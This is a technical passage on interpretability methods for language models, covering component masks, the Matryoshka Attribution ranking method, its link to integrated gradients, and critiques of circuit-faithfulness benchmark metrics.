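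These results show that a few neurons can control the verb, but not that the model normally uses them to choose it. The learned values may be ones that ordinary text never produces. To make a verb singular, for example, one neuron's learned value was −1.00, the lower limit of an LSTM's hidden state. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model stores grammatical number in other neurons and that the ones they found only trigger that storage. Giving the neurons their values from a real sentence with a singular subject would test whether normal values have the same effect.

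In another intermediate case, Arora and colleagues train masks over every MLP neuron and attention head at every token position, so the result shows which components matter and at which tokens. There is still only one mask per task, which works for templates, where, for example, the fifth token has the same role in every sentence, but wouldn't work for a collection of ordinary reviews.

### One ordering for circuits of every size

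Most component masks, like token masks, require someone to choose how strongly to penalize open gates. Each penalty gives a mask of one size, so finding a smaller circuit takes another training run. Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), instead learns a single ranking of components. The top 10 components form one circuit, and the top 20 form a larger one that contains it.

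Each of the $N$ components has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. A training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N - 1$.
2. Draw an input and its contrasting input.
3. Compute the gates from the scores and the budget.
4. Run the model on the input. Each component outputs a mixture of the value it computes in this run, weighted by its gate $\alpha_i$, and its value on the contrasting input, weighted by $1 - \alpha_i$.
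5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favor the original answer over the contrasting one.

The gates in step 3 are

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

The shift $c_k$ is the same for all components, and a simple numerical search finds it. Because the gates always add up to the budget, opening one gate closes others, so MAttr needs no sparsity penalty. It also needs no random gates, because its gates are smooth.

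With three components A, B and C and a budget of 1, every gate starts at 1/3. Suppose that opening A further would raise the logit difference at a rate of 6, B at a rate of 3 and C at a rate of 0. The average rate is 3. In plain gradient descent, each score moves by the learning rate times the gate's slope, $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac29$, times the component's distance from the average. With a learning rate of 3, A gains $3 \times \tfrac29 \times 3 = 2$ points, B stays at 0 and C loses 2 points. The new scores give these gates:

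| Budget | Shift $c_k$ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every gate opens further as the budget grows, and the order of the gates never changes. Even C leaks, letting something through at a budget of 1. For the final circuit, Arora and colleagues keep the top $k$ components and fully replace the rest, so a ranking that relied on leaks would score badly.

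A fixed order of components can't always give the best set at every size, however. Suppose A alone raises the logit difference by 1, while B and C together raise it by 3 but do nothing separately. The best single component is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives both. Arora and colleagues checked how often this matters by training two older kinds of mask at several sizes. With one method, an average of 97% of the components in a smaller mask were also in a larger one, and with the other the average was 90%. A fixed order therefore seems to do little harm on these tasks.

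### The link to integrated gradients

In the first step all scores are equal, so every gate has the same value $t = k/N$. The model then runs partway between the contrasting input ($t = 0$) and the original ($t = 1$), at a random point on the kind of path that integrated gradients follows. Write $L$ for the logit difference and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent and many components, the expected first change in a score is approximately

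$$\frac{\eta}{6}\Big(\mathrm{IG}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i}\, dt,$$

where the derivative is taken with every gate at $t$. The weight $6t(1-t)$ comes from the slope of the gates and emphasizes the middle of the path. Subtracting the average reflects the fixed budget.

From the second step on, MAttr differs from integrated gradients because it measures the higher-scoring components in a model where the low-scoring ones are already mostly replaced.

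### What the benchmark score measures

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its private test set includes names and objects that the public data lacks. For a circuit with a share $k$ of the components or connections, faithfulness is

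$$f(k) = \frac{d(k) - d(0)}{d(1) - d(0)},$$

where $d$ is the logit difference between the original and the contrasting answer. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under $f$ for sizes from 0.1% to 100%.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects did well on this benchmark. MAttr later took first place with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The winning version ranks connections between components. Older masks do worse than MAttr even when each circuit size gets its own mask. For masks over components, training one for each size took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr and scored 0.21 points lower on average. Part of the extra compute comes from longer training, since each older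 mask took 3,000 steps and MAttr took 500.

Arora and colleagues criticize the metric on which they rank first. The logit difference is unbounded, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor values at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because half of it lies between 50% and 100% of the model. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because the complete model works. They therefore propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight.

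The two measures disagree about the version that ranks connections. These are averages over the benchmark's validation data:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAttr | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr, drawing small budgets more often | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients for connections | 1.56 | 0.93 |

MAttr's large lead is therefore not evidence that it finds much better small circuits. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, probably because they leave out parts that reduce support for it, such as the two opposing heads in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues' second metric, intended for explaining the model's full behavior, measures the distance between $f$ and 1, so 0 is the best score. An average CPR of 5.6 implies an average distance of at least about 4.6.

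Changing the training goal can fix this. On ten tasks, Arora and colleagues also trained MAttr to match the full model's output probabilities, much as DiffMask does. CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98, close to the full model's own strength of preference, and compactness stayed at 0.52. This version seems preferable for explaining what a model does, despite its lower benchmark score.

MAttr's rankings partly match the published circuit in GPT-2. MAttr ranks head 9.6, one of the three name movers, high, while integrated gradients and replacing heads one at a time rank it near the bottom. Backup heads may explain the difference, because they can hide the loss of a single name mover. But all the methods rank one of the published backup heads low, so neither MAttr's ranking nor the published circuit is a fully reliable reference.

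### Using one after the other

A token mask suits a question about one decision, such as which words in an application led a model to reject it. A state mask helps locate that information at a given depth. Someone who wants to know how a model handles a whole class of inputs, or which heads to edit, needs a circuit. The sparse interventions are the most direct way to find a small set of neurons that can switch a behavior.

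A component mask identifies which components are in a circuit, but not what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that methods increasingly automate finding a circuit, while explaining what its components do still largely requires human analysis. Wang and colleagues had to examine attention patterns and run separate experiments to learn that some heads pass on a position.

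Token masks can help researchers choose which words to change in the contrasting input when they search for a circuit. If masks for many sentences keep both occurrences of "John", a useful contrast is the same sentence with "Mary" as the giver, which makes "John" the right answer. State masks can then narrow the search to a few positions. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small has 2,016 head-position pairs to consider. Only 432 of these are at the three positions where the published circuit's heads are active ("went", the second "John" and the final "to").

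Hindsight bias can carry over from the mask to the circuit. If the token mask keeps only "Mary" among the names, a researcher might build contrasts that change "Mary" to "Anna" and leave both Johns in place. The heads that detect the repeated "John" would then output nearly the same values for both sentences, so swapping those values would change almost nothing. The circuit search would find the name movers but miss the heads that keep them from copying "John". The researcher can check for this before fitting the circuit by changing each dropped name in turn and seeing whether the model's answer changes.
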